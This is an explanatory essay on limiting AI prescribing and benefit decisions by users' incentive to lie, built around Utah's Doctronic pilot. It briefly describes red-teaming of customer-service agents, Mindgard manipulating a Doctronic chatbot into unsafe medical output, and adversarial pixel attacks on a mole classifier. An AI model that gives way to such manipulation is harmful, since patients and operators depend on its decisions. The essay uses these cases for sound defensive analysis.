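# Limiting autonomous AI decisions by how much users gain from deceiving them

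## When the people an AI system serves gain by lying to it

Some AI systems decide whether people get things they want, such as a prescription, an unemployment benefit or an insurance payment. These systems rely heavily on what applicants tell them, and some applicants gain by lying. How much they gain varies widely between kinds of decision. An operator can use that variation to set a system's scope, meaning the decisions, users, amounts and products it may handle without a person deciding.

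An AI system that renews prescriptions might receive two requests. One patient wants more atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The other wants a stimulant prescribed for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Both say they have taken the drug for years, that it works and that it causes them no trouble. Suppose the system gets 99 in 100 decisions right for honest patients, whichever drug they ask for.

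The two requests still carry very different risks. Hardly anyone wants atorvastatin without needing it, and it has little resale value. Stimulants have eager buyers. They are controlled substances, drugs whose supply the law restricts because people can abuse them, and they invite drug diversion, the movement of a prescription medicine from its lawful medical use to misuse or resale. Some of the people asking for the stimulant will therefore have learned the right answers beforehand, and the figure of 99 in 100 carries no information about them. Utah's pilot of AI renewals draws its line in this place. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) puts atorvastatin on the formulary, the fixed list of medicines that the service may renew, and excludes controlled substances in favour of "medications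 with low abuse potential". (Doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*)

### Authorised users with a reason to lie

The person lying about the stimulant has a genuine account, has passed the identity check and answers the system's questions. In an outside attack, by contrast, someone steals a password or breaks into a database. Prompt injection is also different, because the attacker gives a language model text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its operator. A lie about symptoms contains no instruction, and even a perfectly secured system will accept it. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents against this kind of user, who has a personal goal and no interest in disruption. In one example, an airline customer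 falsely claims to have bought insurance.

Lies also differ from ordinary mistakes. A patient who misremembers a dose may err in either direction, and the error does not change when the operator rewrites the questions. People who lie tend to give answers that favour approval, and they change those answers to suit the new questions.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) was an early account of this problem in medicine. Computer scientists already knew that small, deliberate changes to an input could flip a model's output. In the paper's demonstration, a classifier rated a photographed mole benign with more than 99% confidence, then malignant with 100% confidence after the researchers altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The paper's lasting contribution was to point out that people within health care had a motive for such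 deception, since providers already shaped their records to get claims past insurers' automated checks. The researchers knew of no sophisticated attacks in health care at the time, but cruder versions were widespread.

Some motives for deceiving an algorithm are decent. The paper imagines a doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid and types phrases chosen to get the prescription past an insurer's risk-scoring algorithm. In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), the same researchers suggested asking whether the people running an algorithm and the people sending it data have mismatched incentives. They allowed that in many applications the answer may be no. With atorvastatin prescriptions, for example, there is almost no mismatch.

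A user can lie by claiming something false, such as an invented symptom or a laptop theft that never happened, or by hiding something true, such as a second income or a contraindication (a condition that makes a drug unsafe for that patient). Medical billing has examples of both. Finlayson and colleagues describe "upcoding", in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it performed. They also cite advice on the Endocrine Society's website that providers omit the code for metabolic syndrome when billing for a patient with obesity, because insurers tend to refuse the combination. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) cites a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions, after which people under-reported owning one by 16% on a follow-up survey to look less wealthy.

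False claims and hidden facts need different defences. An operator can demand evidence for a claim, such as a police report or a photograph of a pill bottle, but no photograph can show that a user has no second job. To find a hidden fact, the operator usually needs an independent record, which is information about the user from a source the user does not control, such as an employer's wage report or a pharmacy dispensing database. Information that reaches the system only because the user supplied it is self-report. Photographs and documents feel more solid than a typed answer, but they count as self-report too because the user chose them.

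### When a lie pays

A user's motive to deceive is what the user expects to gain from a false statement, after accounting for the cost of making it and the risk of getting caught. This is usually modelled using the economics of crime. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, people offend because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and no special psychology is needed to explain it.

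In Becker's formula the offender keeps the proceeds even after a conviction and pays the punishment out of them. That fits a thief who has spent the money better than it fits an applicant whom the system turns down. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, sets out a later version in which an offender who gets caught receives no gain and pays the penalty as well. Adapting it to lies takes one more term, for the work of preparing the lie. Suppose a user who is not entitled to anything starts with wealth W and cares only about the average outcome. Honesty leaves W. Lying leaves, on average, (1 − p)(W + V) + p(W − F) − c. Subtract W from both, and lying pays when

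(1 − p)V > pF + c

- V is the value of a successful lie to the user. It can be money, a drug or, for the doctor with the opioid patient, someone else's relief.
- c is the cost of preparing the lie: time, a forged document, a fee to somebody who knows what to say. Eide counts guilt and anxiety among the costs of an offence, and they belong here too.
- p is the probability that the operator catches the lie. Strictly it is the user's own estimate, so a defence that nobody knows about deters nobody.
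- F is the penalty if the lie fails, from a closed account to a prosecution.

Suppose a month's supply of the stimulant is worth $300 to someone with no medical need for it. Preparing the story costs $20, the system catches 30% of such stories, and getting caught costs the equivalent of $100. The left side is 0.7 × $300 = $210 and the right side is 0.3 × $100 + $20 = $50, so the lie brings an average profit of $160. If the drug were instead atorvastatin, worth perhaps $5 to someone who does not need it, and everything else stayed the same, the left side would fall to $3.50. The lie would then lose money even if the system caught nobody, because preparing it costs more than the pills are worth.

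Rearranging the condition gives the detection rate at which lying stops being profitable, p = (V − c)/(V + F). For the stimulant, that is $280/$400, or 70%. An operator can reach this rate without inspecting every case by using audits, which are closer and more expensive checks on a random or selected share of cases. The same inequality gives the share it must audit.

Catching more lies deters lying more than punishing them harder does. In the stimulant example, raising p by a tenth, from 30% to 33%, cuts the liar's expected profit by $12, while raising F by a tenth cuts it by $3. A caught liar forfeits the $300 as well as paying the $100, so raising p makes the liar more likely to lose both amounts. Most of the empirical studies that Eide surveys find that the probability of punishment deters, and that its severity deters rather less. If the operator discovers the lie only after it has paid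 off, and cannot recover the money, the liar keeps V. Becker's original version then applies, and the expected profit in the example rises from $160 to $250.

An operator needs to know which of its decisions will attract liars, and the sizes of V, c, p and F are a reasonable guide to that. The condition is a crude forecast of what any given person will do, but an operator does not need to predict individuals. Plenty of people will not lie for $160, or for much more, and Eide reports laboratory experiments, one with burglaries among the options, in which people did not choose as expected-utility theory predicts.

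### What automation changes

The most obvious change is to c. Forging a payslip or a photograph of a dented car once took some skill, but generative AI can now produce either easily. In hiring, AI assistance can make cover letters less informative about applicants, according to findings cited in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), which models applicants who choose what to report once they know the employer's rule. The paper also discusses a related model in which the employer responds by giving more weight to experience and may then turn away inexperienced applicants who would have suited the job, so honest people can also be harmed when self-reports become less informative.

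Automation also makes repeated attempts easier. Trying ten doctors takes a patient weeks and may make a receptionist suspicious, while ten conversations with a chatbot take an afternoon. If the system catches 90% of false stories and a refusal has no consequences, a user with ten independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. This calculation understates the risk, since a real user learns something from each refusal. It no longer applies once the operator can link the attempts to one person, which is why the Utah agreement requires an identity check meant to stop patients from opening several accounts.

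When no person is watching, users may feel less guilt and less fear of an awkward moment, which lowers c, and their estimate of p may also fall. How far either falls is an empirical question. F often drops to nearly zero, because a chatbot that politely declines imposes no penalty. V can rise when approval is instant. Eide notes that the gains from crime often come immediately while the punishment comes later, and instant approval widens that gap.

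The most important change when AI replaces human officials may be that successful lies become easier to copy. Human officials differ, so a story that persuades one may fail with the next. A single model deployed across a whole state gives roughly the same answer to the same story every time, so once one person finds a story that works, others can copy it with almost no effort. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of job interviews conducted by AI, collected 167 Reddit comments, largely about how to get through these interviews, including by deception. Forty-one Reddit users and nine interviewees described planting keywords in their answers. Others faked enthusiasm, with forced smiles or sustained eye contact, for software they assumed was tracking their faces. The comments show that people trade methods, but not how often the methods work.

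Automation can help the operator too. Software can query an independent record on every request, which a busy clerk will not do, and it can compare thousands of applications for the same suspicious wording. Whether p rises or falls depends mostly on whether such records exist and the operator uses them.

### Why tests on honest users mislead

Developers usually test a system on past cases or on cooperative volunteers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) explain in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, the revised version of their 2018 paper, that problems arise because standard training assumes a stable relationship between what people do and the outcome the system should predict. This assumption tends to fail once decisions have consequences, because people then have a reason to change what they do. The economists Charles Goodhart and Robert Lucas made versions of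 this argument in 1975 and 1976. Goodhart's version, the better known, is that once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Suppose that 1,000 past patients described a certain symptom and 950 of them had it. A system that relies on the description is right 95% of the time. After launch, another 500 people who lack the symptom learn to describe it. The same system is now right for 950 of 1,500 people, or 63%. Further testing on the original 1,000 patients could not have revealed this drop.

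Comparing an AI with human experts does not solve this problem. The Utah agreement cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the company's AI produced treatment plans that aligned with clinicians' plans 99.2% of the time. This is decent evidence about ordinary patients, but if a patient deceived both the AI and the clinician, their plans would have aligned and the case would have counted as a success.

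A better test adds users who want something they should not have. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that serve retail customers, pairing each manipulative customer with at least one honest customer who makes a related, permitted request. Six models failed between 28% and 48% of the manipulative cases in the basic version. In some of these failures, the agent resisted the pressure but then did not deliver what the customer was entitled to. Language models played the customers, which adds uncertainty. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate could move by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

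### What the operator stands to lose

When a liar succeeds, the result is a false approval, a decision to grant something to a person who was not entitled to it. The operator's expected loss per decision is a product:

share of users who lie × share of lies that succeed × loss from each false approval

The two drugs, again with invented numbers, show how much the expected loss from lies can vary. The system catches 30% of lies, so 70% succeed. If one stimulant request in ten is a lie, and each false approval does $2,000 of harm through misuse or resale, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $140 per decision. If one atorvastatin request in a thousand is a lie, and each false approval does $50 of harm, the expected loss is 3.5 cents. The system is equally accurate for honest patients and equally good at catching liars in both uses, but the expected loss per decision is 4,000 times as high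 for the stimulant.

The first factor, the share of users who lie, is the hardest to know in advance because the system itself affects it. Where the incentive condition holds by a wide margin, the share at launch is a poor guide to the share six months later, after word has spread that lying works.

An operator might respond by making the system more suspicious, but this can lead to false accusations, which are decisions that treat honest people as dishonest. Suppose the operator adds a check that catches 70% of liars, the rate at which lying to get a stimulant is no longer worthwhile, but also flags 5% of honest users. Among 1,000 stimulant requests, 100 of them lies, it flags 70 liars and 45 honest patients. If the check then deters the liars, it still flags the 45 honest patients. Escalation, which means passing a case from the AI system to a human decision-maker, can spare some of those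 patients a wrongful refusal, but it adds delay and takes staff time. Among 1,000 atorvastatin requests, the same check flags about 50 honest patients and catches, on average, less than one liar.

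## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement that lets Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot, use AI to renew prescriptions. The service opened to patients in January 2026. State law allows the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that licenses a profession to jointly relax a rule for one company and one product, initially for up to a year, and collect evidence on whether the rule should change.

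The main argument for the pilot is access to care. According to Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the agreement, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Doctronic also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A fair comparison is therefore between the AI and a busy doctor approving requests from a queue, whom patients can also deceive.

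### One request, step by step

A patient first opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service, probably CLEAR or ID.me. The check has to meet a federal standard for identity proofing, and it is difficult to fool because a second identity is hard to get. But it only confirms who the patient is, so a patient who plans to sell her own pills passes it with her own driving licence.

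Next, the patient photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Software matches the name on the label to the verified identity and reads off the drug and dose. The patient controls much of this input, since she can edit the picture or submit a genuine label for a drug that her doctor has since told her to stop. If the system cannot match a label, it politely refuses and gives the address of technical support, so F is close to zero, although the identity check ties the attempt to a real person.

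Doctronic then queries Surescripts, whose network carries prescriptions and dispensing histories between US pharmacies and prescribers. The patient does not control these records. If they show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over the case. A forged label for a drug the patient has never taken should also produce a mismatch. The agreement has no specific instruction for an empty dispensing record, but its general rule is that conflicting information triggers escalation.

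Someone trying to deceive the AI therefore does better to start from a real prescription than to forge one. A dispensing record shows that a pharmacy handed over pills, but very little about what happened next. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed information that a clinic's own record may contain and a Surescripts record may lack, including laboratory results, a recent pregnancy, a note that the doctor stopped the drug at the last visit, and a doctor's suspicion that the patient is diverting the drug.

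The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take, and whether they have any allergies, new illnesses or overdue blood tests. It relies on the patient's word for nearly all of this. The dispensing history could reveal a prescription the patient conceals, but the process has no way to check a patient's claim that they don't feel dizzy.

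If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the order to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The system escalates cases that look complicated, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication, and the patient can ask for a human at any point. Most of these triggers depend on what the patient chooses to disclose. Jaiswal and colleagues made this point in *JAMA Internal Medicine* about missing laboratory results and doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

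### What a successful lie can obtain

Other limits do not depend on what the patient says. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already written it. It cannot start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. The AI may not renew anything outside the formulary, which had 192 entries when the parties signed and included no controlled substances.

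These limits work mainly by reducing V, the value of a successful lie. Someone with no prescription gains nothing by inventing symptoms for the AI, because they would first have to convince a human prescriber. Someone who already has a prescription cannot get a higher dose by lying, and each lie yields at most 90 days of pills.

The formulary reduces V further because it consists mostly of contraceptives and drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and asthma. This fits the agreement's aim of "low abuse potential". One of Doctronic's co-founders said he knew of no large black market for statins, such as atorvastatin.

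Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that, when the pilot began, critics feared patients with addictions could manipulate the system into approving prescriptions that a human doctor would probably refuse. The ban on controlled substances addresses this concern well for opioids, stimulants and sedatives such as diazepam. Whether it does so for other drugs depends on how closely the law's list of controlled drugs matches the drugs people will lie to get.

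### Is a drug's legal status a good guide to motive?

US law sorts controlled substances into five schedules, largely by their medical use and potential for abuse. A rule that excludes every scheduled drug appeals to operators because ordinary software can apply it without relying on the AI's judgement or letting patients argue. Six entries on the original formulary, all outside the federal schedules, can be used to test how much the rule misses.

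| Drug | Use on the formulary | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Butalbital with acetaminophen and caffeine | Headache, migraine | Butalbital is a barbiturate. It can cause dependence and dangerous withdrawal. |
| Promethazine | Nausea, allergy | Clinicians report misuse mainly among people who also use opioids. |
| Loperamide | Diarrhoea | The US Food and Drug Administration warned in 2016 of serious heart problems in people who misuse it. |
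| Bupropion | Depression, giving up smoking | Case reports describe misuse, including in prisons, with seizures among the harms. |
| Cyclobenzaprine | Muscle spasm | The evidence is thinner, mostly case reports and poison-centre records. |
| Brompheniramine, dextromethorphan and pseudoephedrine | Cough and cold | Some people misuse dextromethorphan. Pseudoephedrine is a raw material for methamphetamine, so US law restricts its retail sale. |

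The barbiturate butalbital is the clearest example of how a drug's legal status can fail to reflect users' incentive to lie. Federal rules exempt the butalbital combination on Doctronic's list from control, but butalbital combined with aspirin and caffeine is a controlled substance. A person who wants the barbiturate has much the same reason to lie to get either combination. In 2022, the Drug Enforcement Administration proposed ending exemptions of this kind.

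On its public page about the pilot, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state promises that the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances", but the formulary that the parties signed did not exclude all addictive drugs. The state has since removed butalbital and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The changes announced there do not affect the other five drugs in the table.

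Not all five drugs should necessarily be removed. Loperamide has a serious misuse problem, but Americans can buy it without a prescription, so they have hardly any reason to deceive a prescriber for it. The motive to deceive depends on how much more a user can get by lying than by being honest. Promethazine, bupropion and cyclobenzaprine require a prescription, so people who misuse them may have a reason to lie. V for these drugs is probably far lower than for a stimulant and somewhat higher than for a statin. The cough medicine is an odd choice on medical grounds alone, because the pilot is meant for long-term conditions and a patient who still has a cough after a month should see a clinician.

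Relying on the schedules also excludes some drugs unnecessarily. Few people without epilepsy would go to much trouble to get lacosamide, an epilepsy drug in the lowest schedule, so excluding it prevents few lies and sends honest patients back to the waiting list. Legal status is also a poor guide to which drugs people might lie to get for reasons other than intoxication. The formulary includes finasteride, which treats baldness as well as an enlarged prostate. It omits the weight-loss injections that many people want but don't qualify for, but only because it excludes all injectable drugs.

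Legal status works well as a first filter because it is easy to apply, nothing a patient says can change it, and it removes the drugs with the largest V. Someone still needs to go through the remaining drugs one by one, asking who would want each one without needing it and whether they could get it more easily elsewhere.

### Lying to avoid a visit

A patient who doesn't intend to misuse a drug can still have a reason to deceive the system. For example, a woman taking apixaban to prevent blood clots might notice unusual bruising. If she mentions it, the AI should refer her to a doctor, and she may face a delay, a blood test or a change of drug. Otherwise, she pays Doctronic's $4 renewal fee and collects her tablets.

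The lie saves her only $35 and some time, since a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors cost $39 at the time of the agreement. But c is only the effort of answering "no", and p is close to zero because dispensing records don't show bruises, so even this small gain makes the lie worthwhile. Her main reason not to lie is concern for her own health, and plenty of people put off seeing a doctor despite that concern.

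Neither the ban on controlled substances nor the absence of a black market in statins helps prevent this kind of lie, because it doesn't depend on the drug's resale value. The lie can still cause severe harm. For example, sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, and nitroglycerin, for angina, are both on the formulary, and taking them together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A man who wants sildenafil may not mention that he takes nitroglycerin. His dispensing record could reveal it if Doctronic checks for other drugs, but the agreement describes querying the record only as a way to confirm the prescription that the patient wants renewed.

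The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a related objection in a letter of 20 April. The board wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions, and that patients who go without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told Perrone in a personal capacity that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. The board did not discuss dishonest patients, but a patient who gives reassuring answers avoids the reassessment it wanted to protect.

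The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test and that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, said much the same in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Both replies address the concern that the AI will misjudge what patients tell it. They are less reassuring about patients leaving something out, because the physician reads the same answers.

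### The state's decision on medical records

An independent record of the patient's health would help reveal facts that the patient hides. In the May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require one and set out three options. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. Under the middle option, Doctronic would recommend the same two steps and, if a patient declined, ask why. The third would leave the pilot unchanged.

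The office recommended the middle option and made a reasonable case against a strict requirement. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the pilot is meant to reach many of them. Ordinary practice is often no better informed, since most states, including Utah, let pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from the dispensing history alone. The office conceded that this comparison has a weakness, because a pharmacist meets the customer and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while the AI has only typed answers.

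The recommended option is weak against patients with something to hide. They can refuse to share their records and cite privacy, a reason that is also self-reported. Honest patients care about privacy too, so a refusal gives the system little reason to suspect deception.

The case for making medical records optional depends on whether the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a record matters. The office argued that it does, and that strictly requiring records would therefore improve safety only modestly. Yet the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests as a condition for renewing several drugs still on the list, including apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. Nonalgorithmic adds levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and a combination drug for heart failure as medicines that need blood tests to be used safely. These examples are hard to reconcile with the office's argument.

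The proposals for particular drugs deal better with facts that patients don't disclose than the general recommendation does. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the office wanted Doctronic to ask about bleeding, recent use of interacting painkillers and planned procedures, and to escalate any "yes". Those questions will help an honest patient who had not thought her bruises worth mentioning. The office also wanted current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that. These requirements help with a patient who would falsely answer "no", because they don't depend on her answers. The fixed visit also removes most of her reason to lie, since she has to see the doctor whatever she tells the AI.

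### What a fooled chatbot can and cannot do

In 2026, Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, manipulated a Doctronic chatbot into producing unsafe medical output. The reply was that the chatbot Mindgard tested was not the renewal system and could not issue prescriptions.

That defence is reasonable but incomplete, and it depends on a limit outside the model, since a user who completely fools a chatbot with no connection to a pharmacy still gets no drugs. The renewal system is connected to a pharmacy, so its limit has to sit between the model's decision and the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refers to "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. If these are ordinary software that compares each order with the formulary, an order for oxycodone would fail even if a user persuaded the model that he urgently needed it.

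A hard stop of this kind limits the worst outcome, but it does not prevent deception about drugs on the formulary. A formulary check would have allowed butalbital while it was listed, and it would allow apixaban for the patient who hides her bruises. The reply to Mindgard also does not show whether someone could mislead the renewal system in a similar way about a drug it is allowed to renew.

About three months after launch, the state reported that an outside red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had identified potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". The office's own review found that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", which is reassuring about those users but not about the adversarial users the red team imitated.

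### Why agreement with doctors cannot measure lying

The agreement reduces human review in phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article first published by *JAMA Health Forum*, counted the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards".

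The state later tightened the first threshold. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the state still has to approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 uneventful renewals of blood-pressure pills are poor evidence about muscle relaxants.

Doctronic's physicians supplied the data for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in between six and seven of every 100 cases, the AI recommended a renewal that the physicians disagreed with. When the pilot began in January, a state spokesperson cited company data in which the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases.

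On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER published figures for a longer period, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic summarises them. Patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Because those 13 come only from the reviewed renewals, dividing them by 2,317 would understate the problem. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

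The system completes at most about a quarter of its requests. Some patients may have given up or failed the photograph or identity check, and some requests may have gone to a doctor. The low rate could therefore reflect proper caution or just inconvenience. The total does not show how many requests went uncompleted for each reason, or how many lies were suspected.

The agreement rate doesn't provide that count either, because the physicians rely on the same self-report as the AI. More lying can even raise the rate. Suppose 900 honest patients ask for renewals and the physicians agree with the AI on 91% of them, or 819 cases. They disagree on the rest because real patients have untidy histories. If another 100 patients have learned the ideal answers and give them falsely, their histories look perfect, and the physicians agree with the AI on all 100. Agreement rises to 919 in 1,000, or 91.9%,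 even though 100 people received drugs based on false answers.

Other safety figures in the pilot can also miss deception by patients. By its three-month update, the state had received no reports of serious incidents from Doctronic or the public, but patients who get what they want by lying do not usually file a complaint. The agreement requires monthly reports on approvals, denials, agreement rates, complaints and adverse outcomes, with no separate line for suspected deception.

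Deterrence also weakens as review moves to the later phases. When a physician reviews a renewal only after the pharmacy has dispensed it, a patient caught lying keeps the pills, so lying is profitable whenever V is greater than pF + c. In a hypothetical case, a lie is worth $60 and costs $20 to prepare. If physicians review 10% of renewals and catch every lie they see, the penalty has to exceed $400 to make lying unprofitable, and at a review rate of 5% it has to exceed $800. The agreement adds no penalty for patients beyond whatever the general law on prescription fraud provides, and physicians who see only the conversation will miss most lies.

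To measure deception, the state would need evidence from outside patients' conversations with the AI. It could compare the answers of a random sample of patients with their clinic records and blood tests, or send in testers with false stories and count how many succeed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state. If they work from the same conversations, they will improve the estimate of the AI's medical judgement but not the estimate of how often patients lie.

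### Psychiatric drugs and first prescriptions

Utah has extended the approach to other companies, and in March 2026 it signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose chatbot renews psychiatric medicines. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes limits much like Doctronic's. The chatbot may renew only non-controlled maintenance drugs, and it may not diagnose patients, start new treatments or change doses. The state again justifies the program by citing a shortage of care, and the Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health treatment.

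With psychiatric drugs, patients who hide how they are doing are probably a bigger concern than black-market demand. A patient who reports suicidal thoughts or a manic episode can expect a call from a clinician, which some would rather avoid. The May memorandum on Doctronic gives the related example of a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The patient may not mention the diagnosis, and a dispensing record alone may not show it.

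The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's stated rule for all its pilots is that it is less willing to test a use of AI the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo. The rule considers the size of the loss from a false approval, but not how many users will try to cause one. The ban on controlled substances in every prescribing pilot so far indirectly accounts for some of this.

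First prescriptions are a harder case for the rule. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported that on 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced state authorisation for an app that diagnoses and treats acne. (August AI, approved at about the same time, will handle ordinary refills but had not started by early October.) A first prescription lacks much of what protects the Doctronic process, because no human prescriber has already examined the patient for this complaint and there is no earlier prescription to look up. Nolla's system works from structured clinical data and photographs of the patient's face, and a dishonest user can choose which photographs to submit.

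Nolla's scope is correspondingly narrow. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app can prescribe only topical treatments, only to adults and not for severe acne, and that the AI chooses from preapproved treatment pathways and cannot write its own prescriptions. Few people would fake mild acne to get a cream. The limit to topical treatments also rules out isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne that causes serious birth defects, which removes the case where concealing a pregnancy would do the most harm.

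Physicians will approve each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will issue prescriptions itself, and a physician will review them afterward each day. Weekly reviews of a sample will follow until the pilot ends in October 2027. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases. This figure has the same limitation as Doctronic's, but the limitation matters much less for a cream that almost nobody would lie to get.

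## Remote prescribing of stimulants, opioids and weight-loss drugs

Many people would lie to get amphetamine, oxycodone or a weight-loss injection, and most remote decisions about these drugs still depend on clinicians or online questionnaires. The record of those decisions is the best available guide to what an AI system would face if it made them, and the baseline for judging its performance.

### How often doctors spot an actor

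Health researchers sometimes test the quality of care by training healthy people to act out an illness and sending them to doctors unannounced. They call these actors standardised or simulated patients. Some researchers also ask the doctors to report anyone they suspect of acting, which gives a rough measure of how well doctors detect feigned illness.

Rosen and Phillips (2004), in *A Cautionary Lesson from Simulated Patients*, found 12 studies in which actors posed as patients. Doctors detected between 0% and 25% of the actors, depending on the study. Jung and Reidenberg (2007), who reviewed such studies in *Physicians Being Deceived*, put the usual detection rate at about 10%. Specialists may do no better. Rosen and Phillips describe an experiment in which six actors feigned post-traumatic stress disorder at a clinic specialising in it, and the clinic accepted all six as genuine.

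Most of the 12 studies counted only the actors whom doctors caught. In a 1988 experiment with 54 newly qualified doctors, Gordon and colleagues also counted the real patients whom the doctors mistook for actors. The actors complained of a cough, a headache or a frequent need to urinate.

| Doctor's judgement | Actors identified, of 233 visits | Genuine patients misidentified, of 477 visits |
|---|---|---|
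| "Definitely" an actor | 22 (9%) | 10 (2%) |
| At least "probably" an actor | 56 (24%) | 45 (9%) |

Suppose doctors with this level of skill see 1,000 people who want a stimulant, and 100 of them are lying. Most of the people the doctors refuse will be honest, whether they refuse everyone they think is probably lying (24 liars and about 85 honest patients) or only those they feel certain are lying (9 liars and about 19 honest patients).

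These experiments differ from real drug-seeking in important ways. The actors had training and a script, which many liars lack, and the doctors had little reason for suspicion because nobody gains much by faking a cough. A doctor will be warier when a stranger asks for oxycodone by name. Wariness probably raises both columns of the table, though, since a doctor who suspects more people will also suspect more honest ones. Rosen and Phillips knew of no study showing that repeated visits improve detection, although a family doctor might be expected to know her own patients' habits of exaggeration.

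There is less evidence on remote care, but it points the same way. In 2022, researchers in China had ten actors consult telemedicine doctors about hives or a child's diarrhoea. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* reports that no doctor voiced suspicion. The researchers counted this as a detection rate of zero, but the true rate may be higher, because doctors with doubts may have kept them to themselves.

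*Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain* reports a survey of 48 forensic physicians, whose job includes assessing feigned illness. Of these, 81% thought they had few means of detecting it with certainty. Their most common method, which 73% used, was to compare the patient's account with medical tests and clinical history. This suggests that when an AI system escalates a doubtful request, a doctor can add evidence the AI lacked by examining the patient, ordering a test or looking up a record.

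### Done and the 30-second prescription

Everything so far assumes that the person deciding wants to catch liars. Done Global, a California company, shows what can happen when the seller profits from each approval. It sold online diagnosis and treatment of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by monthly subscription, and its clinicians mostly prescribed Adderall, an amphetamine.

In November 2025 a federal jury convicted Ruthia He, the founder and chief executive, and David Brody, the clinical president, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distributing them, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted He of conspiring to obstruct justice (US Drug Enforcement Administration, *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced*, 2026). On 7 July 2026 a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined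 each $1 million.

The release puts the volume at more than 37 million pills, although one official quoted in it says more than 40 million. The DEA describes a $100 million scheme, while *Founder/CEO and Clinical President of Digital Health Company Sentenced* (2026), from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives the figure as $90 million.

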